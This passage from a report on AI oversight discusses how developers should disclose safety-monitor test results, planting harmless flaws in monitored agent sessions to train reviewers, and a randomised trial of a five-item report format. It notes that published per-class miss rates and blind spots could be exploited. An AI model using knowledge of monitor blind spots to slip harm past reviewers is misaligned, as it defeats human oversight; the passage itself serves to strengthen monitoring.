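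A fixed format also can't make a developer candid. Even outside evaluators do not always control what they publish. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5 before METR approved the final text, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators with better access are harder to mislead. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access similar to an employee's and will publish the results of its risk assessments. But evaluators may still be unable to publicly describe a weakness they know about.

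Two rules would make selective disclosure harder. The developer could register its pass mark with an outside body before testing, as STREAM recommends, so it can't move the mark after seeing the score. An outside evaluator could also choose the classes of planted problems and keep them secret until the test is over. Otherwise, a developer could plant only the problems its monitor is good at finding. Neither rule would reveal a blind spot that nobody has thought of, so the report should never present its list of classes as complete.

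Some developers will worry that stating a tool's limits drives users away, and the evidence is mixed. In Barg-Walkow and Rogers's experiment, an unflattering reliability figure did not noticeably reduce use, but Erlei and colleagues' fully informed participants still underused a good AI. If a company switched off its monitor after reading that it misses harm spread over several sessions, the company would lose the monitor's protection against leaked passwords. The report should therefore state the claim the result supports as plainly as the limits.

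A developer that publishes its miss rates may also lose sales to a competitor that publishes only "passed". The developer can't solve this alone, but large customers or regulators could require the same five items from every supplier. Attackers could exploit the miss rates for each class, so the public version of the report may have to be less specific than the one for operators.

### Planted failures in routine work

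Even a well-written report only describes failures, and in the Berlin experiments a warning worked much better when people had also seen the aid fail. A company could regularly give reviewers that experience by planting, among the sessions they read, some with problems that its monitor is known to miss. The monitor would pass these sessions, and the reviewers would do the recommended check and soon find out whether they had missed anything. The company would also learn how often its reviewers catch what the monitor misses, which ordinary work rarely reveals.

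Suppose ten reviewers each read 100 passed sessions a week, and one passed session in 1,000 contains a real problem. Each reviewer then encounters a real problem about once in ten weeks and may not notice it. If the company gives each reviewer one planted problem a week, it will have 100 results after ten weeks, enough to estimate the reviewers' overall catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. The planted problems add only 1% to the reviewers' reading, but if each takes two hours to build and later remove, all 100 will take 200 hours of staff time.

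Planting problems also makes them seem more common to reviewers than they really are. In this example, they would seem 11 times as common, which could lead reviewers to check too much elsewhere. The company can reduce this effect by telling reviewers how many problems it plants and reporting the real ones separately. Reviewers might also dismiss a real attack as another exercise, so they should treat every problem as real until a coordinator confirms that it was planted.

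The planted problems have to be harmless even if everyone misses them. A fake leak should use a dummy password and an address that the company controls, preferably in a copy of the session rather than on a live system. The company also needs to vary the problems, because reviewers may learn to recognise the planted ones without getting better at finding real ones. The problems should cover different kinds of error, because the Berlin students' extra caution about missed faults did not extend to wrong diagnoses.

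The evidence for planting problems in routine work comes from laboratory sessions with students, so nobody knows how well the benefit would last over months on the job. A company could start by planting problems for half of its reviewers and comparing how often each half carries out the recommended check.

### A randomised test on release decisions

Researchers could test the five-item report on real decisions. The leading AI developers release too few models for this, but many companies could take part if they update their AI agents every few weeks and a manager approves each update. The researchers would randomly assign each team to receive either the five-item report or a bare "passed" for all its updates, because a manager who had seen the five-item report might remember it when reading a bare "passed" later.

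One group of teams would receive only the result and a link to the full technical documentation, so that every group had access to the same information. A second group would receive the five items and the same link. A third would receive what the second did, and its managers would also go through one practice release in which the monitor missed a planted problem.

Before some releases, a coordinator would plant a harmless flaw in the monitor's stated blind spot. If the team did not find it, the coordinator would remove it before the update went out. The main outcome would be how often teams found the flaw before approving the release. Researchers would also record how much teams checked outside the blind spot, how long they delayed releases, and whether they stopped using the monitor.

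A short interview before approval could show whether a manager understood the result. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes testing whether decision-makers grasp what a decision is for and what would follow if they got it wrong. Comparing managers' answers with what they then did would help distinguish those who misread the report from those who understood it but had no time to act.

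Suppose teams with the bare result find 30% of the planted flaws, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. If all decisions were independent, they would need a little over 90 decisions in each group. But decisions by the same team tend to be alike. With six decisions per team and a moderate correlation of 0.3 between them, they would need about 40 teams in each group, or 120 altogether. Several large companies would probably have to cooperate.

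The researchers should also compare how much operators' checking increased inside and outside the blind spot before they call the format a success. If it increased equally in both, an instruction to "check everything" might have worked just as well.
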